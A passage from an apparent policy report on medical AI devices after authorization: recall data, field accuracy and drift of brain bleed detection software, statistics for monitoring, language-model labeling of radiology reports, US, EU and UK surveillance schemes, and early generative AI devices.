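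Ren's data also allow a rough test of whether adverse event reports come before recalls. Devices with reports in MAUDE were more likely to have a recall, and the rate was highest, at 8 of 16, among those also mentioned in European regulators' safety notices. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no record in either source, so their problems were apparently found in some other way, such as through the maker's own tests or a customer's complaint that never became a report.

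By November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls in Lee's study were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall doesn't prove that hospitals are still using a faulty product, because it may be open only until the FDA confirms that every customer has installed the correction.

### Whether missing studies predict recalls

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the maker, the specialty and the period of clearance. This link is a strong argument for requiring more evidence before authorization.

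The results of Ren and colleagues are less clear. Before adjustment, makers had recalled 2.6% of devices that had a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those that had none, and 7.2% of those whose summaries did not say. Most of this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices. Devices with missing information then had a recall risk 1.39 times as high as devices with a study, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true risk could be somewhat lower or several times higher. Ren and colleagues still present missing information as a risk factor because they accepted any link they judged at least 80% likely to be in the stated direction, a looser standard than most medical research uses.

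Equipment may explain part of the raw difference. A company that adds an AI feature to a scanner can often get clearance without a clinical study, and scanners have more parts that can fail. If the scanner is then recalled for a loose bolt, it still counts as a recalled device with no clinical study. In Ren's analysis, combining software with equipment raised the risk of a recall more than fourfold, a much larger effect than that of lacking a clinical study.

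Company size also complicates the link between missing studies and recalls. Public companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee's team suggests that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Public companies may also have more customers to find faults, and larger departments to investigate complaints and file the paperwork. The available data can't separate these explanations, so the link is plausible but uncertain.

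### The loss of FDA reviewers

Interpreting adverse event reports requires people who understand the software, and the FDA lost many of them in 2025. Five current and former agency scientists described the cuts to Reuters. The main group of AI specialists, the Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability, had grown to about 40 people by early 2025. About 15 of them left or lost their jobs in the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff.

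The specialists advised the officials who decide on applications. They tried to make AI models fail by testing them in many clinical situations, and they checked whether performance got worse over time. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled since the cuts. The number of applications was also growing.

Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services, said that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting experts in AI and digital health. The staff numbers come from insiders and describe early 2025, so later hiring may have offset some of the loss. Nobody has shown that the cuts led the agency to authorize an unsafe device or overlook a report. But an expert needs to follow up when a report records only that an AI program gave a wrong result, and the FDA had fewer experts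 to do this while it was authorizing more devices.

### The four dates

| | TruDi's AI features |
|---|---|
| First available | 2021 (the system itself in 2018) |
| Wide use | Unknown |
| Evidence from outside the maker | None on the AI's accuracy; Reuters' count of reports in February 2026 |
| Action on that evidence | No clear date; none of the recall notices gives AI as the reason |

Reports on TruDi accumulated in a public database for more than four years before Reuters published its count. Anyone could have counted them earlier, but hospitals deciding whether to buy or keep the system would still not have known how many operations it had been used in.

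## Brain bleed detection software and the new monitoring schemes

Several companies sell software that flags possible bleeding inside the skull on CT scans of the head. Hospitals in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia have tested it, so it is a good case for asking whether anyone would notice if an authorized device got worse. Results differed widely between hospitals, but none of the tests described here followed one product at one hospital from year to year. Such tracking requires reliable diagnoses for hundreds of scans at a time, and the monitoring schemes that regulators and professional bodies are building differ in who must supply those diagnoses.

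### Brain bleed software in hospitals

Bleeding in or around the brain is an emergency, and CT is the usual way to find it. The software flags suspected bleeds so that the radiologist can read those scans first, but the radiologist still reads every scan. The FDA cleared Aidoc's version in 2018, and Viz.ai, which makes the stroke alert, sells another.

*Beyond FDA Clearance* (Dapamede, Khosravi et al., 2024), from Emory University, provides the most direct comparison with clearance figures. It evaluated a brain bleed product on 14,637 head scans between April and October 2023. The product's sensitivity was 92.2%, compared with 93.6% in the clearance test, and its specificity was 90.3%, compared with 92.3%. Both differences are within the clearance test's margin of error.

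A second product, which looks for blood clots in the lungs, had lower sensitivity at Emory than in its clearance test (80.3% compared with 93.0%) but higher specificity (98.0% compared with 93.7%). A higher threshold for raising an alarm would cause both more misses and fewer false alarms, so the lower sensitivity doesn't prove that the product was worse at recognizing clots.

Four other evaluations of brain bleed software report how often its alarms were right. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, tested Aidoc's software in a Geneva emergency department and hid its results from the radiologists. Zia, Fletcher and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, tested it at a busy trauma center in Melbourne. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage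 Diagnosis* covers Viz.ai's product. The largest evaluation, *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), used scans that radiologists read remotely for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The product was Avicenna.AI's CINA, according to RSNA's *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (2024).

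| Product and setting | Scans | Share with a bleed | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc, Geneva | 2,153 | 15.4% | 84.0% | 73.2% |
| Aidoc, Melbourne | 1,446 | 14.7% | 85.7% | 81.8% |
| Viz.ai | 4,203 | 9.2% | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| Avicenna CINA, VA | 61,704 | 2.7% | 75.6% | 21.1% |

At the VA, nearly four in five alarms were false. This rate was higher than at the other sites mainly because bleeds were rarer among the VA's patients. If bleeds had been as common there as in Geneva, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 36% of the VA's alarms would have been false.

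Some results are better. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* reports a sensitivity of 93.6% on 2,960 scans. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, software built into the scanner found 51 of 52 bleeds, though only 57% of its alarms were correct. Researchers at a hospital in Seoul ran four commercial products on the same 436 scans and found sensitivities of 85% to 92%, according to *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (2026). But the researchers had excluded 179 of the original 615 scans, including 71 with interference from metal and 21 blurred by movement, and a hospital that buys one of these products has to use it on those kinds of patients too.

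### Differences between patients, sites and scanners

Even the same product can give very different results. Pedrini and colleagues list five other evaluations of Aidoc's software, with sensitivities from 68.2% to 92.3%. But the evaluations checked the software against different standards. Geneva used the senior radiologist's final report, while in Melbourne a neuroradiologist read every scan a second time. A careful second reading finds small bleeds that a routine report may leave out, and each of those can count as a miss for the software.

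The patients differ as well. In Melbourne the software found 90.1% of bleeds in patients already in the hospital, 82.1% in emergency patients and 53.8% in outpatients. The last figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 13 bleeds. At Emory, sensitivity was also lowest in outpatients, at 87.4%. Zia and colleagues suggest that outpatients more often have older bleeds, which look less bright on CT. In Geneva the software found only two of eight long-standing bleeds beneath the skull's lining, and most of the other bleeds it missed were small.

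If a hospital extends the software from its emergency department to outpatients, overall sensitivity may fall even though sensitivity for emergency patients hasn't changed. Combining the two groups in a monitoring program could make this drop look like a fault in the software.

The scanner seems to matter less for missed bleeds than for false alarms. Pedrini and colleagues point out that hospitals with different manufacturers' scanners report the same kinds of misses, which suggests that the software is the cause. But among 200 flagged scans from 37 American practices, Aidoc's false alarms were more common on Philips scanners. The sample is too small to show how much more common, but the difference is a reason to check the software again after buying a new scanner.

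### Effects on radiologists' work

VA radiologists spent an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds on scans that the software had wrongly flagged, compared with 8 minutes 38 seconds on scans it had correctly left unflagged. Over 4,464 false alarms, the extra minute adds up to about 77 hours. The software may not have caused all of that extra time, because the scans it wrongly flags, such as those with calcium deposits that look like blood, may take radiologists longer anyway.

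A study at the University of Alabama at Birmingham found no benefit from Aidoc's software on nearly 10,000 scans. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, radiologists were less accurate when using it, and their reports on scans with bleeds took longer. In Melbourne, 9 of the 26 radiologists who answered a survey said they never used the software. It was only on separate computers in the reporting rooms, and many of its alerts were for inpatients whose bleeds the doctors already knew about. After the hospital raised this problem, Aidoc added a label for patients the software had flagged in the previous week.

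The software can still help as a second reader. In Geneva, trainee radiologists missed 12 of 331 bleeds and the software missed 53, but it flagged six of the 12 that the trainees missed. Senior radiologists found all of those without it, so the benefit would have been earlier detection.

### Whether performance changes over time

Drift is a change in one place over time, so differences between hospitals are not drift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews the evidence on drift in medicine. Most of the measured examples are models that researchers built to predict risks. Models that predicted deaths in Maryland hospitals worked well for more than a year and then gradually got worse. The performance of models for the risk of heart surgery declined on British data from 2012 to 2019. Over nine years, seven models for kidney injury continued to rank patients well, but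 their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates.

Research on medical images contains similar warnings. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested breast ultrasound models after an imaging software update, and only some maintained their performance.

*From model failure to system harm* cites an example from routine care, a model that the VA's health system used nationally and whose alarms became less accurate over time. None of the evaluations above shows such a decline for authorized brain bleed software, but most cover a few weeks or months at one hospital and could not have detected one.

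Vela and colleagues studied 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields and found a decline over time in 91% of them. This is the source of a widely repeated figure, which appears in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* by Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) as the claim that more than 90% of AI models can get worse over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will decline. The same caution applies to brain bleed software, where drift is much less well documented than the figure suggests.

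Drift in authorized devices is plausible, because their patients and scanners change too. No one knows how often it happens, partly because few people can check. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), cites a review in which only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, by Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025), says that most hospitals that buy commercial AI can't measure its performance themselves and have to rely on the vendor.

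### Watching inputs, outputs and diagnoses

The cheapest kind of monitoring tracks the software's inputs, comparing each month's patients and scanners with a baseline from when the hospital installed the software. It can detect a new scanner or group of patients within days, but it can't show whether the change affects accuracy.

Another approach is to monitor the software's output. A common method is the cumulative sum chart, which adds up small differences between the actual and expected number of alarms until the total crosses a limit. If a hospital expects 12 alarms per 100 scans and gets 10, it may ignore the difference. If it gets 10 per 100 for two months, the total will cross the limit and trigger a warning. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a trial of such charts for chest X-ray software, with an adjustment for patients' age and sex. The researchers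 lost part of their evidence because the system kept raw data for only 30 days and they extracted one site's records too late.

*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, which may be illustrative, of how this kind of monitoring could lead to action. A software update in week six changes the pattern of results from one scanner. A warning follows in week seven, staff pause the AI while they fix how it prepares images, and the pattern is back to normal by week ten.

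A change in the number of alarms is hard to interpret without diagnoses. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 head scans, 8% of which show a bleed, and its software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The software will raise about 1,180 alarms. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, the number will drop to 1,100. But the number would also drop to about 1,100 if the software were as accurate as before and the share of scans with a bleed fell to 7.1%, which might happen in a mild winter with fewer falls on ice.

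A third approach is to run other AI models on the same scan. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a panel of models that checks a commercial product's result on each scan without access to the product's inner workings. If the panel's result differs from the product's, the radiologist has reason to trust the product less on that scan. The researchers tested the method on 2,919 scans. The method helps with individual patients, but models trained on similar scans may miss the same faint bleeds, so their agreement doesn't establish that a result is correct.

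Only comparing the software's results with the true diagnosis measures accuracy directly. Dolin and colleagues recommend making this comparison a formal statistical test. The hospital decides in advance how large a fall in performance it will tolerate, then tests whether the actual fall is larger.

### How many scans a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the software's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. In a normal distribution, those choices correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842. The number of true bleeds the hospital needs is then approximately:

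n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The two square roots reflect how much the measured sensitivity varies by chance before and after the fall. The bottom of the fraction is the size of the fall, so detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. To get 69 true cases, the hospital has to examine many more than 69 patients, because most patients don't have the disease.

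| Fall in sensitivity | True cases needed | Exams needed if 8% have the disease | Exams needed if 0.5% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 | About 860 | 13,800 |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | About 3,160 | 50,600 |

A hospital that performs 20 head scans a day would need about six weeks to detect the larger fall and five months to detect the smaller one. Detection would take much longer in breast screening, because only about 0.5% of women screened have cancer. A clinic with 10,000 mammograms a year would need almost 17 months, plus the time it takes for missed cancers to appear.

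These numbers are optimistic because the calculation assumes the original 90% is exact. If the hospital has to estimate that figure from its own earlier scans, it needs about 157 true cases from each period instead of 69 from one. Testing repeatedly also adds false alarms. A hospital that ran a separate test every month, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year. It would need a stricter limit for each test, and therefore more scans.

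Falls in specificity are easier to detect, because there are many more patients without a bleed than with one. A hospital could detect a fall from 95% to 92% with about 420 scans. A small hospital may therefore notice within weeks that its software is raising more false alarms, but take months to learn that it is missing more bleeds.

### Why the diagnosis is the costly part

In the test with 860 scans, about 69 patients have a bleed. The software finds 62 of them if its sensitivity is still 90%, and 55 if it has fallen to 80%. The test therefore has to distinguish between about seven missed bleeds and about 14 among the roughly 760 scans that the software did not flag.

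To test the software's accuracy, someone has to know the correct diagnosis for scans that nobody had a reason to look at again. At the VA radiologists' pace, a second reading of 760 scans would take more than 100 hours, and the hospital would have to repeat it for every test. Checking only the alarms would be far quicker but, as with stroke alerts, would not show which bleeds the software missed.

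Hospitals therefore use the report the radiologist has already written. Five radiology societies, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, accept it as a substitute for the true diagnosis in routine monitoring. The Geneva data suggest that this can work well. If Pedrini and colleagues had judged the software by the trainees' reports, which missed 12 bleeds and wrongly reported about eight, they would have measured its sensitivity at between 83% and 86%, compared with 84% using senior radiologists' reports.

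Those trainees had not seen the software's results. Radiologists in ordinary practice usually have, and the results can influence their reports. If the software misses a faint bleed and the radiologist, reassured, misses it too, the radiologist will report no bleed and the monitoring program will count the scan as a success. A hospital could avoid this by hiding the results for a random sample of scans until the radiologist has finished the report. As with colonoscopy, however, it would have to justify withholding the software's help.

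### Language models that read radiology reports

Reports are free text, so a person or a program has to read each one and record whether it describes a bleed. Large language models can do this cheaply. The Emory team used a small model that ran on the hospital's own computers. On 500 reports that people had labeled, it identified 93% of those that described a bleed and wrongly flagged none of the others.

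Flanders and colleagues had more difficulty with 29,766 scans from 14 hospitals that used Viz.ai's brain bleed software. They had nine language models read the concluding section of each scan's report. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mainly ones where the language models and Viz.ai's software disagreed. The radiologists couldn't tell from 236 of these reports (14%) whether the patient had a new bleed. Some reports said only that nothing had changed since the last scan.

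Of the remaining reports, the best language model correctly classified 85% of those that described a bleed but only 72% of those that didn't. It would do better on ordinary reports, because the radiologists had mostly reviewed difficult ones. Some of the mistakes were systematic, however. The models often misclassified bruising of the scalp, which is outside the skull, as a bleed inside it.

That kind of mistake matters a great deal when most patients don't have the disease. The hospital with 10,000 scans has 800 bleeds, and its software finds 720 of them. Suppose the language model recognizes every real bleed but also labels 1% of the other 9,200 reports as bleeds. That adds 92 false bleeds, of which the software will have flagged only about five. Its measured sensitivity is then 725 out of 892, or 81%, instead of the true 90%. A 1% labeling error therefore looks the same as the decline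 the hospital is trying to detect.

If the error rate stays constant, the hospital can still compare one month with another, and only the level will be wrong. But if radiologists start using a new report template, or the hospital switches to a newer language model, the error rate may change in a way that looks like drift. The 500 reports in Emory's check are too few to rule this out. Even if all 500 had described scans without a bleed, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%.

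Flanders and colleagues also compared their results with those of another group, which used a language model on reports for 332,809 head scans from 37 practices. People checked 200 of those scans and found one mistake and no ambiguous reports. The AI had flagged all 200, so the check provides little evidence about the unflagged scans, on which sensitivity depends.

A good compromise is to have people review only the scans on which a language model and the software disagree. *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring*, a summary on Aidoc's website, describes this approach for lung clot software. The two disagreed on 373 of 11,999 scans (3.1%), few enough for radiologists to check. The process also found four clots that the original readings had missed. It could detect a fall of two to three percentage points in specificity in about three weeks, though it is unclear from the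 summary whether the fall was real or simulated.

Language models can therefore supply most of the labels for routine monitoring, provided that people regularly check them on ordinary reports as well as on disagreements. Because the models rely on the radiologist's report, a bleed that both the software and the radiologist miss will go undetected until the patient returns or someone reads the scan again.

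### The FDA and ECRI

In 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in ordinary use. The request imposed no requirements. In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the safety nonprofit ECRI, announced in a conference speech that the agency had given ECRI a contract to help develop a method for measuring this performance (*ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, Health Data Management, 2026). ECRI is looking for American hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals.

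ECRI has also opened its existing network for reporting device problems to reports on AI. The network could capture incidents that never reach the FDA's database, but like the FDA's system, it depends on someone noticing a problem. The contract could matter more if it leads many hospitals to take regular measurements using the same definitions. A single hospital may take months to record 69 bleeds, while 20 similar hospitals could do so in a few days. Pooling their data would reveal a fault that affects every user, such as a bad update, but it could hide a problem at one hospital unless the program also reports each hospital's results separately.

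Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before buying a device, who has the authority to take it out of use. In an operating room, someone must be able to override the device at once. Whether to suspend it across a whole department and when it is safe to turn on again are separate decisions that may belong to other people.

### The radiology registry and practice parameter

The American College of Radiology, a professional body, has gone further than the FDA in building a working monitoring system. Its registry, Assess-AI, collects the results of AI products along with anonymized information about patients and scans. A language model extracts a diagnosis from each radiology report, and the registry compares it with the AI product's result. A practice can then see how often its software and its radiologists agree, and how that compares with other sites using AI for the same purpose. According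 to the college's announcement, reposted by The ICE Community, the registry covers 12 uses, including detecting brain bleeds, lung clots and blocked arteries in the brain.

The registry's main advantage is that it compares sites. If agreement falls at one practice but not elsewhere, the cause is probably local, such as a new scanner. If it falls everywhere in the same week, a software update is more likely. But the registry relies on reports, so it has the weaknesses described above. Radiologists may have seen the software's result before writing their reports, and two practices with different reporting styles may get different scores for equally good software.

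At its 2026 annual meeting, the college also approved a professional guideline, which it calls a practice parameter, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. It advises practices to list all their AI tools and versions, test each tool before using it, monitor it for drift and define "stop rules". For example, a practice might decide to suspend a product if its sensitivity falls below 80% in two consecutive tests. Setting the number in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but the guideline is voluntary, and such a rule works only if the practice measures sensitivity.

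### Preauthorized change plans

When a maker finds that its software has become less accurate, it may need to retrain it, and a significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new 510(k). The maker can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes which changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release those changes without another application. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI software in December 2024.

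A plan for brain bleed software might allow the maker to retrain the model on images from new scanners. The maker would then have to show, on scans it had not used in training, that sensitivity and specificity were no worse than before. If the new version failed, the maker could not release it under the plan. The maker also could not use the plan to add a new purpose, such as finding tumors.

Change plans make faults quicker to correct, but they don't require anyone to look for faults at each hospital. They may also make monitoring harder by increasing the number of versions in use. *From model failure to system harm* notes that records of software updates and of problems after sale are not fully connected. If a hospital's data for March mix two versions, a serious decline in the newer version's performance may not show in the average. The hospital therefore needs to record which version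 analyzed each scan and start a new baseline after every update.

### Monitoring duties in the European Union and Britain

European law places more of the monitoring duty on makers. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, every maker must have a plan for collecting data on its device after sale. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the maker must also write regular safety reports that include sales volume and, where practicable, how often people use the device. The FDA's adverse event database lacks this information. Makers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if it involves a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health. They must also report a significant increase in less serious problems, which could cover a rise in missed bleeds even if no single miss causes obvious harm.

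Even with these duties, the maker may not know how accurate its product is, because hospitals keep the radiology reports. The safety reports go to regulators and the private bodies that certify devices, so a hospital considering a product usually can't read them.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for hospitals as well as makers. A hospital using a high-risk AI system will have to monitor it according to the maker's instructions. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. The act as passed in 2024 applied these rules to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2, 2028. Under either date, hospitals did not yet have these duties at the end of 2026.

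In Great Britain, stronger rules on monitoring medical devices after sale took effect on June 16, 2025. They require manufacturers to have a surveillance plan, review safety data regularly and report serious incidents within 15 days, half the time the previous rules allowed. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the United States all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use in 2026, and that this will benefit patients only if someone enforces the monitoring and pays for it.

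### Who collects the data, who pays and who can stop a device

| Scheme | Who collects the data | Who pays | Who can stop a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA contract with ECRI (announced November 2026) | ECRI and participating hospitals | The FDA pays ECRI; the hospitals' share is unknown | The hospital; ECRI can only advise |
| Radiology registry and practice parameter (2026) | Participating practices, which send data to the college | The practices, at least in staff time | The practice |
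| Preauthorized change plans (final guidance December 2024) | The maker | The maker | The maker, which can withdraw an update, or the FDA |
| EU device law (since May 2021) | The maker | The maker | The maker or a national regulator |
| British surveillance rules (since June 2025) | The maker | The maker | The maker or the UK regulator |

Under any of these schemes, a hospital can stop using a device, and it can act faster than anyone else, but it can protect only its own patients. A regulator can act for all patients, but Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa note in *PROACTIVE-AI* (2026) that the FDA rarely orders a recall, and then only when the maker refuses to act.

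The American schemes rely mainly on volunteers, and practices that already have the staff to monitor their software are the most likely to join. In the national surveys of predictive models, small and independent hospitals reported doing less of their own testing. The European rules cover every maker, but the makers depend on hospitals for the diagnoses. The most useful addition would be to require hospitals to send makers regular counts of scans, alarms and confirmed misses for each software version. None of the schemes in the table clearly requires this yet, and someone would have to pay for the hospitals' work.

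### The four dates

| | Aidoc's brain bleed software |
|---|---|
| Authorization | 2018 |
| Wide use | Unknown |
| Evidence from outside the maker | By 2021 |
| Action on that evidence | A label for follow-up scans by 2022, after complaints in Melbourne; no clear date for action on missed bleeds |

Zia and colleagues cite 2020 and 2021 evaluations of Aidoc's software. Hospitals that bought it later could have read them, but sensitivity ranged from 68% to 92% across sites, so a buyer would still have had to test the software on its own scans to know what sensitivity to expect.

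## Generative AI in clinical care

Generative AI produces new text, speech or images instead of choosing from a fixed set of results. Its best-known form is the large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In early 2026, 72% of physicians in an American survey were using AI in their practices, mostly to summarize and write. Later that year, the government said the FDA had not yet authorized any device that uses generative AI. Most of what doctors and patients do with generative AI needs no authorization.

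### The disputed first authorization

Mesko found no device using generative AI or a language model on the FDA's list as of September 2026. Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, also told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorized one.

The company UpDoc claimed in a June 2026 announcement that it had the first cleared medical software that uses language models to talk to patients, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The app, cleared on December 23, 2025, helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A clinician enters the starting dose, maximum dose, target blood glucose and rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software uses the clinician's rules to work out the next insulin instruction.

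FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc doesn't mention a language model. It lists clinical studies as "Not applicable" and describes usability tests and software documentation instead. The company may make certain changes without a new application, but the dosing logic must stay deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, Innolitics infers from this summary and a patent that the language model conducts the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose.

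If that is right, the FDA has cleared a product that contains a language model, but not one whose medical advice comes from the model. The conversation can still cause harm. If the model recorded a glucose reading of 120 as 220, the algorithm could work correctly and still raise a patient's insulin dose unnecessarily. The public summary gives no error rate for recording readings.

Other companies are developing products in which the model does more of the medical work. The FDA has given breakthrough designation to tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. A company release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), announced the same status for another report-drafting program in late November. The designation gives a company extra help from the FDA during development and review but doesn't allow the company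 to sell the product.

A few generative AI devices can reach patients without FDA authorization through the agency's TEMPO pilot. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that two of the first four participants, Cadence Solutions and Limbic, use generative AI. Limbic provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Participants must collect and report data on how their products perform in ordinary care. According to FDA's *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, the exemption applies only to care under a particular Medicare payment model, and the agency expects makers to seek authorization eventually.

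### How doctors and patients use it

The best figures on doctors' use of AI come from the American Medical Association (AMA)'s *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,692 physicians conducted in January and February. The AMA reports that over 80% use AI at work, but the exact figure, 81%, is for "any awareness or use". It includes the 72% who named at least one use in their own practice and another 9% who weren't sure what their practice offered. The AMA also says that the share has doubled since 2023, when it was 38%. The 2023 survey had no separate group for unsure physicians, so it is fairer to compare 38% with 72%, which is still a large increase.

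| Use in the physician's practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The first row is the survey's closest measure of clinical question-answering tools, which search the medical literature and answer doctors' questions in prose. Their use may have tripled in two years, but the category doesn't separate products made for doctors from general chatbots. The last row may include FDA-authorized image analysis software. Like the radiology surveys, this one doesn't measure how often doctors use each tool.

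Figures on patient use are weaker. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health. That share doesn't show how many patients rely on chatbots for care. He also said some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Doctors in the AMA survey generally accepted that patients would ask AI general health questions, but nearly half never wanted patients to use it to interpret radiology or pathology results.

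### Why most of this use needs no authorization

The FDA regulates products according to their intended use, so the same language model can be part of a medical device in one product and fall outside FDA regulation in another. A tool sold for writing up visits is an administrative product. A tool that answers doctors' questions and lets them check the sources may qualify for the decision support exemption described in the section on sepsis. That exemption covers only software for health professionals. General-purpose chatbots can answer patients' questions about chest pain without FDA authorization because their makers claim no medical use. If a company sold the same model as an app that tells patients whether to go to the emergency department, the app would probably be a device.

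Some wellness products are also exempt. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives personal recommendations to users of its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The company said the feature needed no FDA submission.

These categories depend more on a product's purpose than on the harm an error could cause. A program that drafts discharge summaries may count as administrative, but if it leaves out a drug allergy, the next doctor could prescribe that drug. The categories also affect what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that until the FDA explains what it will require, many companies are keeping to uses that need no review. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. As a result, the first products to spread have no public file of test results.

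### What the systems can do

Language models can now outperform doctors on difficult diagnostic tests. In a study published in Science in October 2026, Microsoft tested its system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

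This simulation is better evidence than a multiple-choice exam, because deciding what to ask and which tests to order is a large part of diagnosis. The system's advantage on ordinary emergency cases also suggests that it isn't limited to rare diseases. But journals tend to publish unusual cases with clear answers, while many patients in a clinic have a minor complaint that goes away without a diagnosis. A test that includes only people with a disease can't show how often a system would alarm healthy people or order tests they don't need. Real patients also forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and leave before the results arrive. Doctors can examine them, consult a specialist or ask them to come back in a week, so the 47% figure doesn't estimate how often emergency doctors are right. A correct diagnosis in a simulation also doesn't show that a patient would have recovered sooner.

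A field study from Kenya is closer to ordinary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without a language model tool across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool reviewed clinicians' decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent physicians. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped run the study. The gains are much smaller than the differences in Microsoft's simulation, partly because clinicians could ignore the tool's advice. They may also differ in American clinics, where staff have different training and equipment.

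*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 760 evaluations of language models, which found that researchers concentrated on accuracy and measured safety and usefulness much less. Most of Montgomery-Taylor's team work for Google, which sells such models.

### How the FDA might assess and test these devices

The FDA described its early thinking in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper it released on August 18, 2026, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The agency did not address whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

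The FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes four levels of independence. At the first level, the software gives information, such as a heart disease risk score, without suggesting an action. At the second, it tells the user what to do, such as urging a patient to seek emergency care. At the third, it takes actions under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts without supervision.

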